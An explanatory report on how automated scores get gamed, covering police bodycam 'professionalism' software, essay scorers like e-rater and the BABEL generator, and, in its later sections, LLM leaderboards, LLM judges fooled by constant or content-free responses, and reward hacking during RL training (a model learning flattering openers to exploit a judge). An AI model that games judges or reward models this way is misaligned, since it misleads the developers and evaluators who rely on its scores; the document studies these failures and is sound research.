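Truleo's program extracts the audio from each body-camera video, transcribes it and runs the company's own language models over the text, according to Police Magazine's *My Technology Can…Automate Body-Worn Camera Reviews*, which a Truleo employee wrote. PopSci's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’* lists "formality", "explanation", "directed profanity" and "threat" among the tags. Among Truleo's sample phrases, "May I please see your license and registration?" counts as good and "If you move from here I will break your legs" as bad.

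Truleo calculates two kinds of score. A risk score flags recordings for supervisors to watch, based on signs of detentions, arrests, uses of force, pursuits and profanity. A professionalism score comes from a separate model that detects empathy, gratitude, questions, explanations and formal address such as "sir" and "ma'am". Ian Adams, a former police officer who led two of the trials, told Jeff Asher in the podcast episode *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that an officer who explains a lot gets a high grade, one who swears, insults or threatens gets a low one, and standard professional work falls in between.

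At the start of a shift, a dashboard shows officers how they did the day before. Truleo also emails them automatically after a highly professional encounter, or one in which they stayed patient with an angry person. White, who interviewed officers for a trial in Arizona, told Arnold Ventures that they were "acutely aware" of what they could say to get the email.

One rule is easy to satisfy. Officers who use more than 25 words to explain something earn points for professionalism, Adams says in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*. "I stopped you because you ran that stop sign" gives a driver the reason in nine words, too few to earn the points. An officer who adds twenty words about road safety would earn them. Officers can discover this without the formula by comparing what they said yesterday with yesterday's grade.

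### Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two preregistered randomised trials, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and one in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers divided officers into three groups: a control group that worked as usual, a group that saw its own Truleo results, and a group that received the results through supervisors.

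The two agencies improved in different ways. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), officers had significantly fewer interactions that Truleo graded as substandard. In Richland County, which had no outside oversight, officers had more interactions graded as highly professional. Adams and colleagues call the findings "mixed but positive".

The best-known percentages come from an executive summary that the team wrote in 2024, before the article was peer reviewed. The summary covered 220 officers in Aurora and 180 in Richland County over six months. It reported a 57% fall in unprofessional language in Aurora and an 82% rise in highly professional behaviour in Richland County. In Aurora, the fall was 48% among officers who reviewed their own results and 67% among those who got feedback from supervisors.

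The published article and the summary agree on the direction of the results, but the article is more cautious in its conclusions. The summary's Aurora figures also measure changes from each group's own starting point, and it omits the change in the control group. If unprofessional language had fallen by 20% among control officers too, a 57% fall among the other officers would leave them 46% below the control group. That would still be a large effect, but part of the 57% would not be due to Truleo. The published trial results are therefore stronger evidence that feedback changed the scores than the summary's percentages are of the size of the change.

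Adams told Asher that showing officers their own results did more to increase explanations, while giving feedback through a supervisor did more to reduce insults and other unwanted language. He interprets this as a difference between learning and deterrence. The pattern is also consistent with some gaming, because the officers who saw the scoring most directly made larger gains in explanations, which are easier to inflate by adding words.

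The team attributes the contrast between the agencies to their circumstances. This is plausible, since officers under a consent decree may have more reason to fear a bad grade, and a department whose officers rarely swore to begin with has little swearing to reduce. But the agencies also differ in size, region, leadership and the calls they answer, so one trial in each is not enough to show that oversight explains the contrast.

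### When the treatment also supplies the outcome

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start, but Truleo's tags may still have a different recall and false positive rate in each group afterwards. The product that gave officers feedback also produced the professionalism scores, and only some officers had seen how their words affected their grades.

Suppose that officers in both groups give drivers a useful explanation in 30% of encounters. In the control group, the software tags 80% of these encounters and 5% of the rest, so the measured rate is 27.5%. Officers in the other group see their scores and learn to talk for longer. The software still tags 80% of their encounters with a useful explanation, but it now tags 35% of the rest. Their measured rate is 48.5%, which is 76% higher, although drivers receive useful explanations no more often. In this invented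 example, padding alone could produce an increase about as large as the one in Richland County.

According to NHPR, some officers told the researchers that they were purposely changing how they spoke to suit Truleo's scoring. Adams said this left his team with a "So what?" question, because he was unsure whether it matters if an officer has had a change of heart or has merely worked out what he is supposed to do. An insincere explanation can still be useful to a driver. Padding is a more serious problem than insincerity, because it can raise the score without telling the driver anything new.

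The Aurora result is less exposed to padding, because an officer cannot reduce a count of insults by talking more. If officers stopped swearing at people, people heard less swearing, whatever the officers' motives. Officers can still avoid detection by expressing contempt in words the software does not tag, or through tone of voice, which a transcript does not record. They could also mute their cameras, although Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* notes that analysis software could flag muting too.

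Transcription introduces further errors. Aurora did not renew its contract after the first year, and a city spokesman cited concerns about transcription accuracy. If these errors were equally common in every group, they would mostly have made the differences between groups harder to detect, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement. But a misheard word could still change an individual officer's grade.

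People who don't know which group an officer was in could label a sample of encounters from each group, to check whether officers' conduct improved or only their scores. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits.

### Use of force in two Arizona departments

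Another way to avoid the problem is to measure something other than words. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a six-month randomised trial of Truleo in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona. The researchers compared use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations, as well as Truleo's professionalism ratings. The title refers to the idea that officers behave better if they believe someone will review their footage.

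In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. This does not contradict the Richland result, because the two departments together had just under 100 officers, and a trial that small could easily miss a real effect.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. Such corrections are needed because each extra test can produce a "significant" result by chance. With six independent outcomes tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. Testing all six in each department and again in the pooled data raises it to about 60%.

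The pooled evidence on force is therefore too fragile to rely on, and the Apache Junction result comes from one small department. The study also reports Bayesian probabilities, which express how likely an effect is rather than whether it is statistically significant. These may help a police chief decide whether to try the software, but they cannot make up for the small number of officers.

Professionalism ratings rose too little to distinguish from chance, so if the fall in force is real, officers may have been more careful because they expected someone to check rather than because their wording improved. In that case, the software could be useful even if its professionalism score measured nothing of value. Regular human review of randomly chosen videos might work just as well, if officers believed it would happen.

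Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the trial, discloses that it also funded Truleo and local governments that wanted to use it. The results did not strongly favour Truleo, since the main professionalism comparison was not statistically significant.

### AI ratings against trained observers

Two studies compared human ratings with automated ones from a different product, Polis Solutions' TrustStat, which analyses speech and also uses computer vision. The officers in both studies had no reason to adjust their speech to the software, so the results show how well it works before anyone tries to game it.

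*Artificial intelligence in police research* used footage from an earlier randomised trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. Human coders had already recorded specific behaviours in hundreds of clips, such as whether an officer repeated commands. TrustStat then rated the same footage for respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport, without information about which officers had been trained.

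The ratings correlated only modestly with the human coding. Officers who repeated commands got lower scores for respect (r = −0.38, about 14% of variance shared), and officers whom the coders found more empathetic got higher ones (r = 0.22, about 5%). Clarity scores, by contrast, rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noted empathy, so they may measure something closer to authority.

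The study concludes that both methods found an improvement after training, but they found it on different measures. The human coders found that trained officers repeated fewer commands and tried more often to start a personal conversation. TrustStat rated trained officers higher on respect, calm and tone, which the human coders had not rated. It is encouraging that both methods found improvement, but the human coding does not confirm any particular TrustStat score.

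Polis had also designed the training. If the same ideas about good policing shaped both the course and the software, the software might favour officers who had learned the company's style. When the researchers asked how TrustStat generates its scores, Polis declined to explain, citing trade secrets. The researchers therefore recommend using such products only as a first pass to find patterns worth investigating.

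The other check took place in Dallas. For *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, Dolly, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 66 people rate ten police videos for procedural justice, which covers neutrality, respect, trustworthiness and letting people participate. The raters were community members, police supervisors, and university faculty and graduate students. The three groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.5. The researchers found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the software produced equivalent judgements.

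This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. With only ten videos, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. TrustStat's original scores also ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores before comparing the medians. Suppose people score three videos 60, 90 and 100, and the software scores the same videos 100, 90 and 60. Both medians are 90, even though the software has swapped the best and worst videos.

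TrustStat and the human raters gave similar scores to most of the ten videos but diverged on two that showed people in distress who said little or nothing to the officers. On one of these, TrustStat scored participation at 17.2, while the averages for all three groups of people were between 11.3 and 11.5. Dolly and colleagues suggest that the software may be more sensitive to signs of involvement, or that people discounted those signs because of tone and context. For example, the software might rate an officer as inclusive for repeatedly questioning someone who cannot answer, when a person might not.

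A department would particularly want the ratings of those encounters to be right. But the study had to leave out videos with force, serious injury, poor sound or several people talking, so the ten videos were easier to rate than much of what a patrol officer handles. Four of the report's ten authors worked for Polis, although the National Policing Institute ran the comparison.

The institute now uses TrustStat in its own assessments. Its April 2026 assessment of police in Knoxville, Tennessee, used the software to score interactions on overall quality, the officer's efforts to build trust and the civilian's cooperation (NPI, 2026). If officers learn what raises those scores, the checks in Virginia Beach and Dallas will no longer show how far the scores can be trusted.

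### Training officers without showing them a score

The Oakland study did not give officers a score to aim for. Camp and colleagues looked for five behaviours that a department course had taught in 2018: greeting the driver, giving the reason for the stop, reassuring the driver, expressing concern for safety and using formal titles. They compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. The officers did not know anyone was analysing these recordings, though the course had shown them what the same research team found in earlier footage.

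On average, officers used about three of the five behaviours per stop before the training and 3.4 afterwards (p = 0.007). The odds that a stop contained all five more than doubled. The improvement was as strong at the end of the four weeks as on the day of the training.

| Behaviour taught | Change in odds after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for safety | +81% | 0.013 |
| Explicit reason for the stop | +60% | 0.062 |
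| Reassurance | +47% | 0.042 |
| Greeting | +16% | 0.54 |
| Formal titles | +6% | 0.78 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 81% increase in odds would take a behaviour from 50% of stops to 64%. None of the five individual results would be significant after a strict correction for five comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.01. The evidence for an overall increase is stronger than the evidence for an increase in any one behaviour.

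Officers already introduced themselves in more than 80% of stops before the course, which left less room to improve. They became somewhat less likely to use only formal titles with Black drivers, so the training may have backfired on that measure, although the change could be due to chance (p = 0.091).

The study had no untrained control group. The department had planned to assign officers to training dates at random, but only 35.8% attended the session they were first assigned. Of the 122 officers, 68 were recorded only before or only after the training, so the two sets of recordings came from different mixes of officers. When the team compared officers only with their own earlier stops, the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.118). The results suggest that stops in Oakland improved after the course, but they are weaker evidence that the course changed the average officer.

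Teaching people particular phrases can change a lexicon's error rates even when they can't see their scores. An officer who switched from "I hear you", which the reassurance lexicon missed, to a phrase it recognises would raise the count without reassuring any more drivers. In the invented example with a true rate of 60%, a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.10, recall would have to rise to about 0.86 to produce the whole 47% increase in odds. That is a large change, so some of the increase is probably real, but the study gives only one accuracy figure for the lexicon, not separate ones for before and after the training.

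The result for explicit reasons does not have this weakness, because graduate students coded it by hand without knowing whether a stop came before or after the training. The team also checked whether officers invited questions from the driver, which was not one of the five tips, and found that the odds rose by 65% (p = 0.030). An officer who had only memorised the tips would have no reason to do this, so the increase suggests that the change went beyond the phrases. This evidence is tentative because the team added the analysis later and other parts of the course covered the principle of giving people a voice.

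### Burger King's three words

Burger King's headset pilot involves much simpler language than a traffic stop. The headsets connect employees to Patty, an AI voice that runs on OpenAI technology and can recite recipes, remove items from digital menus and warn managers when a drink is running out. The company said it was also exploring a count of "welcome", "please" and "thank you" as a way to improve customer service.

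Burger King told Durbin that Patty was a coaching tool that would help managers recognise their teams, and said its purpose was not "enforcing scripts". The company also said the wider platform would reach all its US restaurants later in 2026.

A manager could use the count to change working conditions, without requiring anyone to say "please" more often for its own sake. For example, a manager who notices that a restaurant's greetings drop off every evening might discover that the shift is short of staff and add another person.

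But employees may respond to what managers can see, whatever the company intends. If managers praise the teams with the highest counts, employees will have a reason to follow a script even if no one enforces it. Police officers in Arizona learned which words earned an automatic congratulatory email, even though that was a small reward. Counts at a drive-through are also likely to miss some friendly greetings, since a cashier who says "Hi there, good to see you again" has welcomed a customer without using any of the three words.

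Burger King has not announced any results showing whether customers notice a difference. It could easily run a randomised trial across 500 restaurants by showing the counts to managers in half of them and comparing customers' ratings between the two groups. The ratings would be independent of the counts, because customers don't see the counts and have no reason to reward the three words in particular.

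### Whether polite words are the improvement

There is a good case for taking the measured gains at face value, since explaining a stop is part of treating a driver well, whatever the officer's motive. White makes a version of this argument to Arnold Ventures. He says the feedback led some officers to explain more, and calls this an important change because research suggests that encounters with communicative officers may be less likely to escalate.

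Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist who worked on the Oakland studies, told NHPR about an analysis of nearly 600 traffic stops. Her team's model could use roughly the first 45 words an officer spoke to predict whether the driver would be handcuffed, searched or arrested. Stops were more likely to escalate when officers began by giving orders rather than reasons. Policing Project reports that researchers at Washington State University similarly found that encounters were more likely to end without violence when officers took time to explain what was happening.

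These are correlations, however, and as Goodhart's warning suggests, they may not hold once a department rewards explanations. An officer who already suspects a driver of a serious crime may begin with an order and later make an arrest, and changing his opening sentence would not remove the suspicion. The Arizona trial is a more relevant test because it randomised the feedback, but its results on force are inconclusive.

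Officers can also use more polite language without making the improvement their department needs. Suppose an officer regularly stops drivers without a good reason, but explains each stop at length and often says "sir" and "ma'am". He would get a high professionalism score based on his language, and his supervisor might congratulate him, even though the drivers' main complaint would be that he stopped them at all. Michael Zimmer, a computer scientist at Marquette University, raises a related doubt in PopSci, asking who defines a good interaction and how.

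Whether a department should reward a tag probably depends on the tag. Fewer insults and more drivers who know why they were stopped are improvements in themselves, so a department can reasonably reward them if it checks that the tags are accurate. A 26-word explanation is no better than a clear nine-word one, and rewarding the extra words wastes the driver's time.

A more direct test would measure how members of the public respond to officers. The plan for the Arizona trial, in Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, included Truleo's measures of gratitude and noncompliance among members of the public. An officer has less control over whether a driver says "thank you" than over whether he says it himself. But a driver may thank an officer out of fear or relief at getting only a warning, so the researchers would still need to ask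 drivers how the officer had treated them.

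## Controlled attempts to raise a score without improving the text

An officer who adds twenty words to an explanation may be padding it or telling the driver something useful, and a field trial that records only the score cannot show which. Testers can avoid this problem by writing text they know is bad, or by changing only the wording of an existing text. If the score rises, the measure is wrong. The longest record of such tests comes from automated essay scoring, where people have been trying to fool the software for 25 years.

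### Experts against e-rater

Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools that used to include two essays. Before ETS used its scoring program, e-rater, on the test, it asked people to try to fool the program. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) gave participants a description of how e-rater works, including the cue words it looks for. They asked each participant to write two essays on each of two questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers who did not know the writers' intentions scored the same essays on the GRE's six-point scale.

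Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, sent in 63 essays. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. The gap between e-rater and the readers was at least one point in 20 of them and at least two points in eight. Attempts to make e-rater score an essay too low succeeded less often, in 10 of 24 cases.

The largest gaps came from repeating paragraphs, either word for word or with the first sentence slightly reworded. Essays that rambled or used faulty logic also scored well if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

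*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study of ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, in which e-rater came within a point of a human reader 93% of the time. On the essays from people trying to fool it, this fell to about 65%, while agreement between the human readers fell only from 99% to 92%. An auditor who had validated e-rater only on essays written in good faith would not have known about its larger drop.

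The experiment may still overstate what the tricks achieved. E-rater at the time bunched its scores around the average, so it would have scored many bad essays too high even if their writers had not tried to trick it. Bunching could easily explain why an essay was overrated by one point, but it is less likely to explain the three essays overrated by three points or more.

### The same answer, scored twice

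A cleaner test compares an answer with an altered copy of itself. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, did this with software that marks short answers. They scored a set of real answers, altered them all in the same mechanical way and scored them again. The result is the score lift:

lift = average score of altered answers − average score of original answers

The alterations imitated what a student might try, such as repeating the answer, adding words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary. A related ETS patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming behavior* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), gives figures for three scoring engines and ten questions. Combinations of up to two repetitions, up to 30 words from the question and up to 30 academic words produced 53 altered versions of each answer.

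On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised the most vulnerable engine's average score by more than a point. On their own, two extra copies of the answer added only 0.18 points on average for that engine, and less for the others. Adding words from the question raised scores somewhat on all three engines.

A student who had to guess which combination to use would usually gain less than these maximum figures. But a human marker might deduct marks for a string of stray words, so the lift may understate how far the altered answers scored above what they deserved. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that Higgins and Heilman also concluded that nobody can tell how vulnerable an engine is from its design without testing it.

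### Why fluent nonsense scores well

The BABEL Generator of Les Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a few keywords and produces an essay of grammatical sentences that are full of long, rare words but have no meaning. One essay about snow and holidays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper In Less Than A Second* reports that Perelman pasted a BABEL essay into MY Access!, a writing tutorial program, and it scored 5.4 out of 6. His web page *BABEL Generator* also lists e-rater's scores for 38 essays.

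ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests, and most of them got a 4 or 5 from the 2014 version of e-rater. None triggered the program's warnings for suspicious text, such as off-topic or overly repetitive essays. A 2016 version, which also measured coherence, lowered many of the scores to 3, still far higher than the essays deserved.

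These scores follow from the way developers build such a program:

1. They collect essays that people have already marked.
2. Software measures features of each essay, such as its errors, the rarity and length of its words, the variety of its sentences and signs of organisation.
3. A linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. Length earns credit because people who write well under time pressure tend to write more. Rare words and connectives such as "therefore" earn credit because good essays contain them.
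4. The program measures the same features in a new essay and adds up the credit. It does not check whether there is an argument for the connectives to connect.

A writer can therefore supply the features without the argument. Suppose an invented scorer uses this formula:

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.05 × percentage of rare words + 0.1 × connectives

A good essay with 400 words, 10% of them rare, and ten connectives scores 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. A nonsense essay with the same length and number of connectives, but 20% rare words, scores 5.

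A scorer can largely ignore content in ordinary essays because people who write well usually also have something to say. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater matched human marks about equally well with and without its two features for topic-specific vocabulary. BABEL's essays broke this connection between form and content. They used such unusual words that they barely overlapped with genuine essays on e-rater's measure of word rarity. A person who saw those values would have been suspicious, but the regression raised the essays' scores because of them.

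Adding a few rare words has much less effect. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment by Bejar, Flor and others in which software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score, so a candidate who memorised a list of such synonyms would usually gain nothing.

### ETS's filters and Perelman's reply

ETS has responded to each trick with a filter. After the experts' attempts, it added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human readers, and other filters now check for essays that share little vocabulary with the question. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features to tell BABEL essays from genuine ones with similar scores, and it made no mistakes on a test set of 41,260 essays.

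They then ran the filter on 434,656 essays from real tests to see how many genuine candidates it would flag. It flagged 90, according to the paper's table. (The abstract gives 76, which counts only one of the five writing tasks.) Human markers had scored 89 of the 90 at 1 or below or judged them unscorable, so the filter would rarely flag competent writers.

The perfect test result applies only to BABEL essays. The classifier was trained on about 87,000 essays from that generator, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays mixing nonsense with sensible text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. BABEL essays scored lower than genuine ones on all five tasks, with little overlap on four of them. On the fifth, where candidates summarise two sources, many genuine essays scored about as low as BABEL's,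 so a cut-off strict enough to catch the nonsense would also flag genuine essays.

Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, objects that the filter solves a problem that does not exist, because no student could run BABEL in an exam room. He says BABEL's purpose was to show that students could insert the features a machine rewards into any paper, however incoherent. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce such text in a test. It is unclear how much a student could gain by hand. The synonym experiment suggests that small edits gain very little, but the writers who fooled e-rater in 2001 did so by hand, with only a description of the program and time to think.

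Under the rule Wendler and Bridgeman describe, fooling e-rater would not by itself raise a GRE mark, because the program only checks a human reader's mark. If the two marks disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes from the human readers alone. A BABEL essay would mostly make ETS pay for a second reading. Nonsense could still earn a good score where software gives the only mark, as in some online practice tests.

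Newer graders have similar problems and remedies. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that their countermeasures made grading systems much less vulnerable, especially when they combined the outputs of several models. They also found GPT-4 promising for recognising gamed answers.

### Constant answers on chatbot leaderboards

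LLM judges now score chatbots much as e-rater scores essays. On an automatic leaderboard such as AlpacaEval 2.0, every chatbot responds to the same instructions, and a judge compares each response with one from a reference model. A chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A high win rate is good publicity for a new model, so developers have a reason to game it.

A chatbot can raise its score without improving its answers by making them longer, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Leaderboards have therefore introduced length controls, which estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of comparisons with answers that are usually twice as long, but only 48% when the two answers are about equally long. Its length-controlled win rate would be near 48%. Style controls adjust similarly for formatting such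 as headings and bold type.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested three automatic benchmarks with a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all top-ranked at the time. The 86.5% is already adjusted for length, so the response must have won mostly through some other influence that the adjustment did not cover.

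The researchers describe the work as mainly a proof of concept. Anyone who read two of the null model's answers would notice that they were identical, though the researchers warn that a language model could write less obvious versions. The scores also date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how a 2026 judge would rate the same text.

### Content-free answers marked correct

Other judges decide whether an answer to a problem is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these judges can accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning, with nothing after it. Training a judge on additional examples made it much harder to fool. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports false positive rates of 54–72% on six open judges for a hand-picked set of ten such responses.

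Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, audited seven open judges with 14 kinds of empty or evasive response. They submitted a response of each kind to 471 maths problems and counted how often the judge marked it correct. The results varied enormously, as the acceptance rates for two of the 14 kinds show:

| Judge | Lone symbol | Stock opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |
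| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |

Larger judges were not always harder to fool. xVerify has half a billion parameters and rejected nearly everything, while a model fourteen times its size accepted most of these two kinds of response. Judges that did better in conventional testing were not always harder to fool either. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model above it in the table, was the more accurate of the two in those tests (0.979 against 0.933), so an auditor who chose between them on accuracy would have picked the one that is easier to fool.

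The newest and largest judge in the audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 responses. That is a clear improvement, but someone trying to game a judge needs only one response that works. Small changes in wording also matter, since the acceptance rate for a particular response could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. A judge that passes a test with a few examples may still accept a close variant. The audit did not include the large commercial models that many evaluators use as judges, which may well do better.

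### How often anyone does it

In all of these tests, researchers chose or designed the text to see whether it would fool the measure. The results show how far a score can move, but they cannot show how often candidates or chatbots produce such text when nobody asks them to. An auditor needs both to work out the damage. Let f₀ be the false positive rate on ordinary bad text, f₁ the rate on text that exploits the measure, and g the share of bad items that exploit it. The overall false positive rate is then:

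f = (1 − g)·f₀ + g·f₁

Controlled tests estimate f₁, but the evidence on g is thin. ETS's filter flagged about one real essay in 4,800, which shows only that hardly anyone writes like BABEL. Memorising an essay that is likely to score well is a far more practical strategy. Wendler and Bridgeman report that ETS dealt with memorised responses by writing new variants of its GRE questions, each asking about a specific aspect of the topic. Some candidates must have been using memorised responses, but this doesn't show how many.

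A gap between machine and human scores does not show whether candidates gamed the machine either. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. This puzzled ETS researchers because they did not see the same gap for Taiwan. Later work suggested that e-rater is too lenient on grammar and gives too much weight to length. Candidates who trained themselves to write long essays for the machine would produce the same gap as candidates who wrote long essays anyway.

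Lyu and colleagues found that a small language model, before any special training, gave one of the 14 kinds of response in only 19 of 174,760 attempts at maths problems, or about one in 9,200. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 63% of content-free ones. If one wrong answer in 9,200 is content-free, the overall false positive rate stays at 2.0%, and the flaw makes no practical difference to an audit. If training against the judge taught the model to make half of its wrong answers content-free, the rate would rise to 32.5%.

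## Language models trained against a classifier

Training against a judge can turn a very rare kind of response into a common one, even if nobody tells the model what the judge rewards. At the rate Lyu and colleagues found for their small model, a developer who generates sixteen answers to each maths problem would get an empty or evasive one about once every 575 problems. Each time the judge accepts one, training makes similar responses more likely.

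### How training picks out wording that scores well

GRPO, a common training method, repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A classifier or an LLM judge scores each response.
3. The software adjusts the model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The adjustment depends on a response's advantage over the rest of its group:

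advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. The judge gives any readable answer 3 points and adds 2 for useful advice. A flaw in the judge also adds 2 points for opening with "Great question!"

| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Useful advice with the phrase | 7 | +1.4 |
| Useful advice without the phrase | 5 | 0 |
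| Vague advice with the phrase | 5 | 0 |
| Vague advice without the phrase | 3 | −1.4 |

The phrase and the useful advice are worth the same, so this round reinforces both equally. Later rounds will probably favour the phrase, because adding two words to every answer is easier for a model than improving its advice.

The usefulness of the advice affects training only through the score in step 2. After that, the software uses only the number, so a 5 for flattery has the same effect as a 5 for good advice. The model can therefore learn to game the judge without a word list or any intention to do so.

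### When the true score starts to fall

Many developers train a chatbot against a reward model, a classifier that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before it does harm. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both the small model's proxy score and the large model's "true" score.

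The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The team measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in the true score followed one of two formulas:

- Picking the best of n responses: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
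- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, that is d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from a larger batch would raise the proxy score but lower the true one. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for batches of up to 60,000.

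The fall in the true score suggests that the responses with the highest proxy scores had something in common that the proxy wrongly rewarded. Random error could not easily explain it. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking high-scoring responses would still raise the true score, though by less than the proxy score.

Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better results. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model as a safeguard, but it worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its "true" score came from another model rather than from people.

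The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Length is an obvious way to game a preference score, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

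### Less toxicity, and worse text about minorities

Researchers had already found side effects when they used toxicity classifiers to make language models less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed documents with high Perspective API scores from a model's training data, filtered its outputs with a second classifier, and steered its internal activations away from toxic text. These methods also optimise a model against a classifier, though without a repeated loop of output, score and update.

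The scores improved. The team had the model continue each of many harmless prompts 25 times. With the original model, 44% of the prompts produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With the strictest data filter and the output filter together, this fell to 1%. Human raters also found the cleaned-up models less toxic, so much of the improvement was real.

However, after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives, according to the raters. A real drop in toxicity can produce this result by itself, because the classifier's precision falls as toxic outputs become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same.

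With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept optimising for a lower score would partly be training the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this kind of damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One steering method raised perplexity to 2.1 times its original level on harmless tweets in what the study calls White-Aligned English, and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. In a test of another method, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

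According to Xu and colleagues, a language model optimised against a toxicity classifier avoids African-American English and words for minorities because the classifier treats both as signs of toxicity. The classifier learns this from its training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions the minorities it targets.

The bias also affected the audit. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most strictly filtered model with the openings of tweets in each dialect. Perspective gave a high toxicity score to at least one continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-Aligned English ones. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both, although they read only 100 continuations per dialect. The models in both studies were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are dated, but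 a stronger model can learn the same bias from the same labels.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

Many developers now use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the need to see a doctor", for one prompt. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

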